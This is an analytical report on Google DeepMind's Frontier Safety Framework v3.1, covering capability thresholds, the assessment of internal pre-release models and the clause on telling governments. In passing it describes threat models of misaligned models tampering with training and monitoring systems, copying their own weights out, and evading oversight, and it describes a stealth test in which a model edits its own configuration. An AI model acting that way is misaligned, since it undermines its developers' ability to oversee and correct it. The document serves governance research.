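# What governments and the public are told when a Google DeepMind model reaches a dangerous capability level before release

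## Google's framework and the use of models before release

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which Google uses in its chatbot, its search engine and many of its business products. Since May 2024, Google has had published rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, for detecting when a model has become capable enough to pose severe risks and deciding how to respond. Google's employees can use a new model before anyone else can, so a model could reach that level while nobody outside the company knows it exists. Whether outsiders would then find out depends on Google's promises, the law and, failing those, whether someone inside the company tells them.

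### From training run to release

A model begins as a training run, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model becomes good at predicting its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Further training, known as post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, write code or carry out long tasks. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts them all as one model if their base capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run. A single model in Google's sense can therefore have many versions, and the one employees have before release may be more capable, or less safe, than the one customers get.

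Employees might use a checkpoint to write software, run experiments or look for security holes. Google may then give access to a small outside group, such as its "trusted testers", before general release. This order is not fixed, and internal use continues after release because there is usually a newer checkpoint to try by then.

The public normally first hears of a model when Google announces it as a product. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model of autumn 2026, while outside use was still limited. On 30 September, it said it would withhold the model from the public for the time being and release it only to a limited group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

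Google usually publishes safety documents at general release or later. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents on how Google designed and evaluated each model, dates Argon's card 13 October, the day of its general release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that its safety report was still missing. Critics considered this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Publishing on this schedule does not alert the public to a model while only employees have it.

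### Why internal use can matter

Before release, a model poses little risk of misuse by outsiders, because attackers can't get help from a model they can't access. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk of misuse by its own employees. But some other dangers exist even when no customer has access to the model.

One risk is that the model speeds up AI research. A model that writes good training code or designs good experiments helps its owner build a stronger model sooner, and the stronger model helps with the next. Google DeepMind recommends very tight security for models that could automate research because an actor with unrestricted access and enough computing power might reach far more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time". That recommendation is about theft, but the same thing could happen inside Google, which has far more computing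 power than most thieves. If it did, everyone else would have less time to prepare for the results and no obvious way of knowing that.

This does not seem to have happened yet. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

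A model can also do damage through the access that employees give it. An agent that maintains code or runs experiments at Google may hold permissions that no customer's chatbot would have. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend, it can use those permissions to pursue them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, gave this as a reason for extending Google's safety reviews to some internal uses, citing "a model's potential for undirected action" and the likelihood that Google would build such models into its own development process. A misaligned model may be able to tamper with the systems that Google uses to train and monitor its models.

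Theft is another risk, whether or not Google has released the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove any safeguards Google has trained into the model. An unreleased model may be a better target because it is newer. Google's security measures also have to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company.

### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google organises the framework around the capabilities that would make such harms possible. The framework covers four risk domains, three of which concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation, or using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI models, with misalignment.

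In each domain, Google sets at least one critical capability level (CCL), at which a model without mitigation may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". To set these levels, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities each would require. When a model reaches a CCL, Google wants a safety case, which is an assessable written argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

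Google added tracked capability levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of the framework, in April 2026. They are set below its CCLs and cover harm that is "significant but not severe". A model that reaches a TCL requires a proportionate assessment and proportionate safeguards, but not the safety case. Google considers capabilities at this level risky in their own right. This distinguishes TCLs from alert thresholds, which Google also sets below its CCLs, but only as a warning that a model may soon reach one.

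There are five CCLs and two TCLs. The security levels in the table follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Higher levels protect the weights against more capable attackers. Google added to this scale its own "Level 2+", which includes extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Level | What it takes to reach it | Recommended security | Google must accept the remaining risk before |
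|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 (critical) | Helps actors with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | External deployment |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Helps the same actors, with a material risk of significant harm | None specified | External deployment |
| Cyber uplift 1 (critical) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | External deployment |
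| Harmful manipulation 1 (critical, exploratory) | Can substantially shift beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | External deployment |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Can grasp its own situation and get round basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None specified | External and high-risk internal deployment |
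| ML R&D acceleration 1 (critical) | Has substantially sped up AI progress through its use | 3 | External and high-risk internal deployment |
| ML R&D automation 1 (critical) | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | External and high-risk internal deployment |

The boundary between the two kinds of level is unclear. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. It also calls the definition of the stealth level notably vague, and says this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

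The two ML R&D critical levels are the ones a model is most likely to reach through internal use. The acceleration level more or less presupposes internal use, because a model reaches it only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has in fact moved substantially faster than its historical rate. Google attaches no number to "substantially". For the cyber level, a tester with access to the model can at least try to measure what it can do, but no test of the model alone would settle whether AI progress has sped up. Google expects any acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Much of the evidence would be about how fast Google's own researchers are working, and Google holds that evidence.

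The automation level is more demanding. The model must be able to do all the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost. The natural reading of "any team" is every such team, so a model that could replace some teams but not others would not reach this level. Nor would a model that could replace them all but at ten times the cost.

### What counts as deployment

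The last column of the table depends on terms that Google defined in a glossary new to version 3.1. External deployments are "model releases to entities outside of Google". They include general releases and low-risk external deployments, which are "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations". Giving a model to a few trusted testers outside Google therefore counts as an external deployment, even if the public doesn't know the model exists.

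Internal deployments are "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". High-risk internal deployments are also restricted to employees, but involve "use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D.

Under Google's framework, these definitions affect when the company must judge whether its deployment safeguards are adequate. If a model reaches the cyber critical level while only employees have access, Google expects adequate security for the weights but need not judge its deployment safeguards until it wants to give outsiders access. If the model reaches an ML R&D level, Google must make that judgement earlier, before any high-risk internal deployment. The framework does not require the judgement for ordinary internal use or further development of the model in either case.

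It therefore matters a great deal which internal uses Google regards as high-risk. In 2025 Flynn and colleagues wrote of "large-scale internal deployments", whereas the 2026 glossary defines high-risk uses by their purpose and does not mention scale. The newer test seems better, because ten engineers who hand their research over to a model are a bigger concern than ten thousand who use it to edit email. But purpose is harder to judge than scale. An agent that fixes bugs in training code is doing a kind of ML R&D, and it is unclear when fixing bugs becomes automating research. Google leaves the decision to accept risk to "the appropriate governance function", and one criticism in the GovAI analysis is that the framework does not identify who makes which decisions or who can block a deployment.

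### The version in force

Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind lists it on its frontier safety page after versions 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025) and 3.0 (September 2025). *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September 2026 that it was still the newest version listed.

It is not certain that Google applied version 3.1 to Gemini 4 Argon. Its October 2026 report on the model has a chapter headed "Loss of Control", and version 3.1 has no domain of that name. The report's headings also give no version number, whereas Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro stated that it had followed "our FSF v3". The Argon headings do include "CCL & TCL Assessments", which rules out the older editions, because tracked levels (TCLs) did not exist before 3.1. The "Loss of Control" chapter also covers ML R&D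 risks and alignment, the two subjects that 3.1 merged into one domain. An edition issued in the few weeks after Rijo's article would also fit these facts, but the simpler explanation is that Google applied 3.1 and changed the label. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the term "loss of control" appears in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in several companies' safety policies, though policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what it concretely means.

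### Who the outsiders are

Government bodies can receive information from Google in confidence, and some can demand it by law. Google says it aims to share information about dangerous models under certain conditions, but only with "appropriate government authorities", not the public. A state emergency office, a national testing institute and a foreign regulator have different powers and do not necessarily share information with one another.

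Contracted reviewers are organisations that Google brings in to test a model or check its reasoning. They may see a model well before the public does, but Google chooses them and agrees terms that can limit what they may disclose. The framework provides for external experts "as needed", but according to the GovAI analysis, Google does not specify when it would involve them or what information it would give them.

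The public, including journalists, independent researchers, customers and Google's competitors, depends mostly on what Google chooses to publish or what others pass on. Trusted testers know that a model exists and can see some of what it does, but they may not know how it scored on Google's tests for dangerous capabilities.

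## How Google learns that a model has reached a capability level

Version 3.1 of the framework describes how Google checks its models for dangerous capabilities, with methods ranging from a quick comparison of benchmark scores to a full assessment. The only firm deadline for the full assessment is the first time Google gives a new model to anyone outside the company, so a model that stays inside Google has no firm deadline.

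### The checks before a release

Google DeepMind commits to assessing a new frontier model for critical capabilities "prior to the first external deployment". Most of the assessment consists of early warning evaluations, which test for the abilities that a harmful use would require. Google tries to give the model enough computing time and scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps) to approximate the systems that people are likely to build with it.

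Google then compares the results with its alert thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a model can cross an alert threshold without reaching the critical capability level (CCL). Google gave Gemini 3 Pro hacking challenges that would test an experienced security professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL.

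When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards and security measures. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had instead suggested extra capability assessments for that situation. It is sensible to change a threshold that triggers too early, but the company changing it is also the one that would have to act when a model crosses it.

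Google has recalibrated its alert threshold for CBRN threats at least once. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better on a biology benchmark but did not reach it under version 3.0 of the framework, which Google called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google may be right, since benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether someone could make a weapon. But a result that triggers an alert under one version may not trigger one under the next.

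Google may also not know for a while whether a model has reached a capability level. It at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN critical level, and decided only after further analysis that it had not. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a formal designation for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", under which the company applies safeguards as a precaution. Version 3.1 does not mention this designation, so it is unclear whether Google still uses it.

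Google first gives later versions of a model a lighter check, which it calls a material capability change assessment, typically when a post-training run ends. It looks at the new version's origin, size, benchmark scores and the kinds of data it handles, and compares it with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. It may also run shortened early warning evaluations. Google requires another full assessment before external deployment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

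The "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept that risk. Google describes its governance structure only as including "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", and its report on Gemini 3 Pro attributes the launch decision to "Google's internal decision making processes". Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave Google DeepMind in September for the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but less independent of those who manage Google's relations with governments.

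### What applies to a model that stays inside

The framework does not require Google to run a critical capability assessment on a model that only employees use. A footnote also exempts low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if the governance function would accept the remaining risk "even if the model has reached" a critical or tracked level. Google can therefore assume that the model has reached the level instead of testing it, which may be safe but leaves Google without a finding. Digital Journal reported that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group, but it is unclear whether Google considered that release low-risk.

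Some passages suggest earlier testing. Google says that it manages risk "throughout the model development process", before and after deployment and on various checkpoints, and that its approach allows it to monitor a model's capabilities over the whole lifecycle. But it qualifies the commitment to manage risk throughout development with "as appropriate", and it does not say which checkpoints it will test or when.

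Google's practice looks better than its wording. It tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on an earlier version similar to the final one. So Google probably knew a lot about the model's abilities before release. But it had to assess Gemini 3 Pro anyway because it was preparing the model for customers, so this is only weak evidence about what Google does with a model it has no plans to release.

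The check after post-training is a firmer commitment, and Google does not limit it to versions that it intends to release. But Google describes it as a comparison with a checkpoint that has already had a full assessment, and a model from a new training run has no such checkpoint. Google very likely compares a new model with the previous generation, but the framework does not commit it to doing so. This is somewhat backwards, because Google's commitments are firmer for an update to a model it has already assessed than for a new and possibly much stronger one.

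Google's clearest commitment on internal use concerns the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Once a model has reached this level, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of the danger from misalignment, taking high-risk internal deployments into account. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google does not specify how often it will carry out these assessments. More importantly, the commitment applies only after someone has established that the model has reached the level.

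Google would probably test for this TCL much as it tested Gemini 3 Pro, because it took the TCL's definition almost word for word from an exploratory critical level in version 3.0 of the framework. For that level, it gave Gemini 3 Pro eleven situational awareness challenges and four stealth challenges. In one of them, a setting severely limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only if it detects the limit and edits its own configuration. Google could run such tests on an internal model within days of training, but the framework sets no deadline for them.

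The best argument that Google must assess some internal models comes from its rule on high-risk internal deployment. Once a model has reached the stealth level or an ML R&D level, such deployments may "take place only after" the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google can't reliably follow this rule without knowing which models have reached those levels, so the rule implies some testing beforehand. But this is an inference, and Google's criteria for accepting risk don't cover a model that hasn't been assessed, since they all start from what "the inherent risk assessment indicates". A team that used an untested model to automate experiments would clearly breach the rule only if the model turned out to have reached one of the levels.

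### Misuse by employees

The rule on high-risk internal deployment does not cover the CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels, so a Google security team could start using a model that has reached the cyber CCL without the review that the rule requires. Google must still consider whether the model's weights are secure enough, but it can meet this condition by judging its existing security adequate.

Google DeepMind says it treats the domains differently because, in its current assessment, "baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" effectively address the risk that employees will misuse a model at these levels. It first gave this explanation in version 3.1, although version 3.0 had already limited the requirement to external deployment.

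A model seems less likely to be misused while only Google employees have access to it. Google knows who its employees are, can watch what they do on its systems, and can dismiss them or call the police. A public chatbot has vastly more users, and Google has vetted almost none of them. For CBRN threats in particular, the chance that a would-be attacker already works at Google and has access to the right model seems small.

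But these controls mostly determine who gets access, and do much less to limit how people use it. An employee may use a checkpoint that refuses fewer dangerous requests than the version customers will get. An intruder who steals an employee's login gets the employee's access without passing a background check.

Google also seems more worried about insiders stealing a model than about insiders misusing it. Its Security Level 2+ adds "dedicated insider risk teams" to the ordinary standard and lists background checks for staff with sensitive access as an additional measure, whereas the passage on misuse treats background checks as part of the baseline. The two passages can be reconciled, because stealing the weights does more lasting damage than misusing the model at work, and Google may already apply measures that it recommends to others as extras. Still, the GovAI analysis *Google DeepMind’s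 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that people increasingly recognise insider threats as a serious risk for frontier AI companies, and Google offers no evidence for its more relaxed view of insider misuse.

The argument is weakest for cyber attacks. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills can be dangerous inside Google even if no employee is malicious, and it may be running close to the systems it could attack. Google addresses that danger through the stealth and ML R&D levels. A model could reach the cyber level before either of those, although a model that can't get around basic oversight is less likely to do serious damage unnoticed.

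Even if Google is right about its employees, this is only an argument against requiring extra safeguards for internal use. Google would still need to test the model to know which level of security the weights should have.

### Judging AI research from the inside

For most dangerous capabilities, Google needs to interpret its test results conservatively, because someone else might try harder than its own testers. A person planning an attack, for example, might spend months getting a model to help with one problem. Google DeepMind sees less need for this caution with ML R&D, because it thinks it unlikely that anyone else will work much harder at such research than Google does. It may therefore judge whether a model has reached the ML R&D levels from both evaluations and its own progress at accelerating research.

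This is reasonable, and probably better than using benchmarks alone. In 2025 Google judged Gemini 3 Pro against the ML R&D levels largely with RE-Bench, a set of limited research tasks published by an outside group. Google estimated the model's performance over 32 hours from 16 attempts at each task. Its combined score was "substantially below the alert threshold". A high score would have shown that the model could do short, well-defined pieces of research, but not whether Google's researchers were getting more done.

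The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Anyone with access to a model can give it research tasks and dispute Google's score, but to dispute a claim about acceleration, they would need to know how quickly Google's projects moved before and after employees got the model, and how much computing power and staff each project had. They would also have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without the model, which is difficult even for Google, because research might also speed up when the company buys more chips. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is a finding about Google's research operation as well as the model.

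Google also has a reason to prefer concluding that a model has not reached a capability level, since the opposite conclusion would call for a safety case and stronger security. Without a numerical threshold, even honest people could easily decide that a speed-up is not yet substantial.

Google also can't find that a model has reached the acceleration level until employees have used the model, because this level depends on what the model's use has already achieved. A review before the first high-risk internal deployment will always be too early to find this. Google would have to rely on its alert threshold. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that it might base this threshold on its own research progress instead of evaluation scores. Version 3.1 lets Google use expert assessments and other information for any alert threshold. The automation level doesn't have this timing problem, because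 it depends on what a model can do, which Google can test in advance.

### Three months of internal use

Suppose Google finishes a model from a new training run on 1 March. Employees use it until the end of May, when a better model replaces it, and Google never releases it. The table shows what version 3.1 would require. Version 3.1 does not prescribe a form for most records, so the last column lists what each check would naturally produce.

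| Check | Would it happen? | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Material capability change assessment after post-training | Likely, but not certain for a new model with no assessed checkpoint | Benchmark results and a comparison with an earlier model |
| Shortened early warning evaluations | At Google's discretion | Test scores |
| Critical capability assessment | At Google's discretion, because there is no external deployment | Findings for each capability level |
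| Response plan | Certain if Google finds that the model has crossed an alert threshold | The plan, which may consist partly of a new threshold |
| Judgement that the weights are secure enough | Certain if Google finds the model at any critical or tracked level | None specified |
| Periodic misalignment assessments | Certain if Google finds the model at the stealth level, but perhaps only one in three months | A residual risk assessment |
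| Review before high-risk internal deployment | Certain if Google finds the model at the stealth level or an ML R&D level and considers the use high-risk | A residual risk assessment, a safety case for a critical level, and the governance function's decision |

Everything Google must do depends on a finding, but the checks that could produce one are either optional or only likely to happen. If the model were an update to one Google had already assessed, the first check would be almost certain to happen, but a full assessment would still be optional.

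If employees use the model only to draft documents and fix ordinary code, Google could retire it without ever testing it for dangerous capabilities and still have followed the framework. If they use it to run machine learning experiments, Google should have reviewed that use in advance, but only if it knew that the model was at the relevant capability level. Three months is also a short time to notice that AI progress has departed from its historical rate. By June the researchers would be using a different model, so it would be hard to tell which of the two was responsible for the change.

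Google reviews its own adherence to the framework at least once a year, and its corporate governance bodies then look at the result. Someone might ask at that point why the model had no assessment, but employees might have stopped using it nearly a year earlier.

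## The framework's clause on telling governments

The framework's half-page policy on telling governments is under the heading "Disclosures". If Google DeepMind assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share "relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this will make frontier AI safer.

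Once Google has a finding, the clause applies whether or not the model has been released, including to models that only employees use. This makes it the part of the framework most likely to lead Google to alert a government to a dangerous internal model.

### The conditions

The clause applies only if Google itself concludes that a model has reached a CCL. This excludes any model Google hasn't tested and any model that has crossed an alert threshold but not reached the CCL. If an outside tester thought a model had reached the cyber level and Google disagreed, the clause would not apply.

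The word "unmitigated" probably excludes the most cases. Google releases a model at a critical level only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a release that follows the framework should hardly ever trigger the clause. The clause could still apply to released models whose safeguards later fail and to unreleased models whose safeguards aren't ready. For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels, even an unreleased model may not qualify, because Google thinks its ordinary controls on employees already deal with insider misuse, which would leave theft of the weights as the main risk.

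Google also doesn't say how much a risk must be mitigated before the clause no longer applies. Nearly every model has some safeguards, so if "unmitigated" meant "without any mitigation", the clause would almost never apply. Google more likely means that the safeguards are inadequate.

Google doesn't define "material" either. The CCLs already concern severe harm, so the word presumably excludes cases where such harm is very unlikely. Google also uses the word to define its tracked level for CBRN threats, which a model reaches when it creates a "material risk" of attacks causing significant harm. A model can therefore pose a risk that Google calls material and still fall outside the clause because it has not reached a CCL.

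The risk must also be to "overall public safety", which seems to exclude harm confined to Google or a few of its customers. This condition is harder to apply to the ML R&D levels. Google worries that models at those levels could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which affects everyone but doesn't directly injure anyone. Google could reasonably decide either way on whether this is a public safety risk.

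Even if a model meets all these conditions, Google only "aims" to share information. Google uses firmer language elsewhere in the framework, where it says, for example, that it "will carry out" periodic assessments of models at the stealth level. If Google considered telling a government and decided against it, it would be hard to show that it had broken a commitment. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* mistakenly reported that Google "will share" information in these circumstances, which would be a much stronger policy.

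Google also chooses which authorities are "appropriate". It has its headquarters in California and its AI laboratory in London, and sells products in most of the world. It could satisfy the clause by telling one agency in one country, even if that agency had no power to act and didn't pass the information on.

Finally, sharing must help the safety of frontier AI. This rules out notices that Google considers pointless, and perhaps some that would be useful for other reasons. For example, a health ministry might want to know that a model can help people make a pathogen so that it can stock up on vaccines. The vaccines would protect the public without making the model safer. If Google sincerely believed that a particular government would react badly and make AI development less safe, the clause would also give it a reason to say nothing.

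Most of these conditions are sensible individually, since few people would want Google to report every minor risk to every government. But all of them have to hold at once, and Google decides whether each one does.

### What Google may share

The framework lists three kinds of information that Google may give to a government: the characteristics of the model that bear on the risk; evaluation results, including how Google designed the tests and whether it checked that the results were robust; and its mitigation plans, including how it expects them to reduce the risk.

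An expert agency could use the test design as well as the score to judge whether Google had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. It could also review the mitigation plans and point out attacks that Google had overlooked, perhaps using intelligence that Google doesn't have.

But the list leaves out some of the most important facts about an internal model: how many employees are using it, what they are using it for, what permissions it has on Google's systems, and whether it has already done anything alarming. An agency could receive everything on the list and still not know whether Google was relying on the model for much of its research or not using it at all. Google also doesn't mention letting the agency run its own tests on the model. It could still offer any of this, since it only says what the information "may include".

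Google can also hold back items on the list. It will share them only "where appropriate", with adequate confidentiality and security, and after considering whether they are proprietary or sensitive. The security condition is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. But nearly all of Google's test results, training methods and plans are proprietary, so it could use the allowance for proprietary information to withhold almost anything a government might want to see.

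### What the clause leaves out

The clause sets no deadline, so Google could tell a government the day after its finding or six months later, when employees might already have moved on to a stronger model. It also names no authority or contact, so no agency can know that Google should inform it. An agency that hears nothing can't tell whether Google has no dangerous models, has decided not to share, or has told someone else.

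The clause doesn't cover tracked capability levels (TCLs). This is understandable for CBRN threats, since Google reserves its strongest measures for severe harm. The omission matters more for the stealth and situational awareness level, because a model that could undermine human control is dangerous inside the company even before release, and a government might well want to know about it.

Google makes no promise in the clause to tell the public. It "may also consider" giving information to other external organisations, which could mean other AI companies or research groups, so that they can learn from each other and coordinate. It also doesn't promise to confirm later that it notified a government, even after it has released or retired the model and secrecy matters less.

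### How the clause developed

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version and described its three components: identifying dangerous capabilities, testing models for them, and applying mitigations. Telling governments was not one of the components, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) mentioned it only as future work.

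| Version | What would prompt disclosure | Recipient | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | For example, a model meeting evaluation thresholds | "Relevant stakeholder bodies" | Google is "exploring internal policies" |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | A CCL that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | Google aims to share information |
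| 3.0 (September 2025) | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Google aims to share "relevant information" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | As in 3.0 |

The idea in version 1.0 was in some ways better than the clause that followed. A model would meet the evaluation thresholds before it reached a CCL, so outsiders would have had some warning. Google was also aiming to test its models each time their effective compute (a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither interval depended on a release. Google was considering whether to share "post-mitigation outcomes" in some cases, so the recipient would have learned the results. It had not committed to any of these measures.

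In version 2.0, Google DeepMind stated an intent to disclose, but with a later trigger. The post announcing this version, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), offered the clause as an example of working "collaboratively with partners across society". The clause is a stronger commitment than "exploring", but it covers a narrower kind of disclosure.

The later edits to the clause are minor. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind inserted the word "relevant" and changed the purpose from "the development of safe AI" to "safety of frontier AI". The new wording is perhaps slightly broader, because it more clearly includes the safety of models that already exist. The only change in version 3.1 was to the spelling of "organisations".

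Changes elsewhere in the framework have mattered more, because the clause applies only to CCLs and Google has redefined them. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower ML R&D level if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, and Google gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Since version 3.0, the model must actually have been used in this way, and Google has removed the example. Under the earlier definition, Google could have concluded from tests alone that a model was at this level and told a government before employees relied on it.

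Version 3.1 also narrowed the clause's coverage of misalignment. Version 3.0 had two exploratory critical levels for models that might undermine human control. Google turned the lower one into the stealth TCL, which the clause doesn't cover. It dropped the higher one, for models that could undermine control even while Google monitored their written reasoning, without adding a separate level to replace it. A model with that ability would now come under the clause only if it also reached one of the remaining CCLs. However, Google might never have applied the clause to misalignment under version 3.0, since it had called its approach to misalignment in that version "illustrative only".

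Version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, that might approve the response plan when a model crossed an alert threshold. Google removed these names from later versions. No version specifies who decides whether to tell a government.

### Three invented cases

Suppose Google tests an unreleased model and finds that it has reached the cyber CCL. Only employees have access, and Google judges the weights secure enough. By Google's reasoning about insiders, the risk is mitigated, so the clause doesn't apply. If Google later adds safeguards and releases the model, the risk is still mitigated. A government could therefore never hear anything under the clause, even though the model reached a critical level months before the public knew it existed.

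Google can accept a risk for reasons that have little to do with mitigation. When it decides whether to release a model at this level, it may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. If they do, Google's model adds less danger, and Google may find the remaining risk acceptable even though the other companies' models don't mitigate it. On a strict reading of the clause, Google should still consider telling a government. On a looser reading, "acceptable" and "mitigated" mean the same thing, so it doesn't have to. The looser reading seems closer to how Google would use the clause in practice.

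Suppose the tests are inconclusive. The model helps novices with some steps towards a biological weapon, and Google cannot rule out that it has reached the CBRN level. Google was in roughly this position with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before further analysis put that model below the level. The clause requires an assessment that the model "has reached" a CCL, so as worded it doesn't apply. One could argue that Google should treat a possible CCL as a real one, as it did when it applied safeguards to such models as a precaution. But if it has applied the safeguards, it can say that the risk is no longer unmitigated, and the clause still wouldn't apply.

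In the third case, Google never plans to release the model. Researchers use it to design and run experiments, and after some months Google concludes that AI progress has sped up substantially, which puts the model at the ML R&D acceleration level. Outsiders have the fewest other ways of finding out in this case, and the clause's requirements are hardest to determine.

Google would need a safety case and a decision to accept the remaining risk before any further high-risk internal deployment. If its governance function is satisfied, Google can call the risk mitigated and tell nobody. If not, the deployment should stop, which removes much of the immediate danger. The clause fits best between the finding and the decision, when employees may already have been using the model for months. Without a deadline, Google could reach that decision before telling anyone.

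The clause can also be read more broadly, to cover risks that Google's safeguards don't address. The safeguards Google describes for these levels, such as monitoring the model and limiting its permissions, mainly address misuse and misalignment, and strong security addresses theft. None of them gives the rest of society more time to adapt to faster AI progress. Google recognised this problem in version 2.0, where it wrote that the ML R&D levels "may require measures beyond security and deployment mitigations" so that social institutions could keep up. If Google still believes this, part of the risk remains unmitigated however good the safety case is, and telling a government would be an obvious way to start dealing with it. The broader reading seems better, but nothing in the framework commits Google to it.

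### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it will also publish an analysis within 30 days. This rule depends on the company's own judgement and doesn't cover an internal model that is dangerous only because it could help with weapons. Anthropic may redact both kinds of document, but in a Risk Report it must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy's list of governance commitments includes no duty to notify a government, though governments can read what Anthropic publishes.

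OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development when a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, regardless of release plans. OpenAI's conduct is more informative about disclosure than its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the public that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. This was a choice about one model, and OpenAI's rules may since have changed. Twelve days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

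The GovAI analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that both companies have also published separate documents on how they meet legal requirements, so their voluntary policies may not include all their commitments. Google appears to keep everything in one framework. The analysis welcomes this, but suggests that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### Should Google have this discretion?

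One argument for leaving the decision to Google is security. A report on how a model could help with a cyber attack might be useful to an attacker, and thieves can learn where to look even from the news that such a model exists. Governments suffer breaches too, and a company required to send details to an agency by a fixed date might have to do so before it was confident that the agency could protect them.

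This is a good argument for being careful with the details, but a weaker one for letting Google decide whether to give notice at all. Google could tell an agency that a model had reached the cyber level and withhold the test material until the two had agreed on a secure way to share it. OpenAI told the public about Astra without explaining how to carry out an attack.

Trade secrets raise a similar issue. Evaluation results can reveal how strong the next product will be, and a description of the model may reveal how Google built it. A leak could cost Google a lot of money, and the fear of one might make Google less frank. But a short notice would need only the capability level, the date of the finding and whether employees were using the model. Confidentiality would still matter, because even this would reveal something about Google's progress. If Google withheld anything else, it could at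 least tell the agency so, much as Anthropic discloses its redactions.

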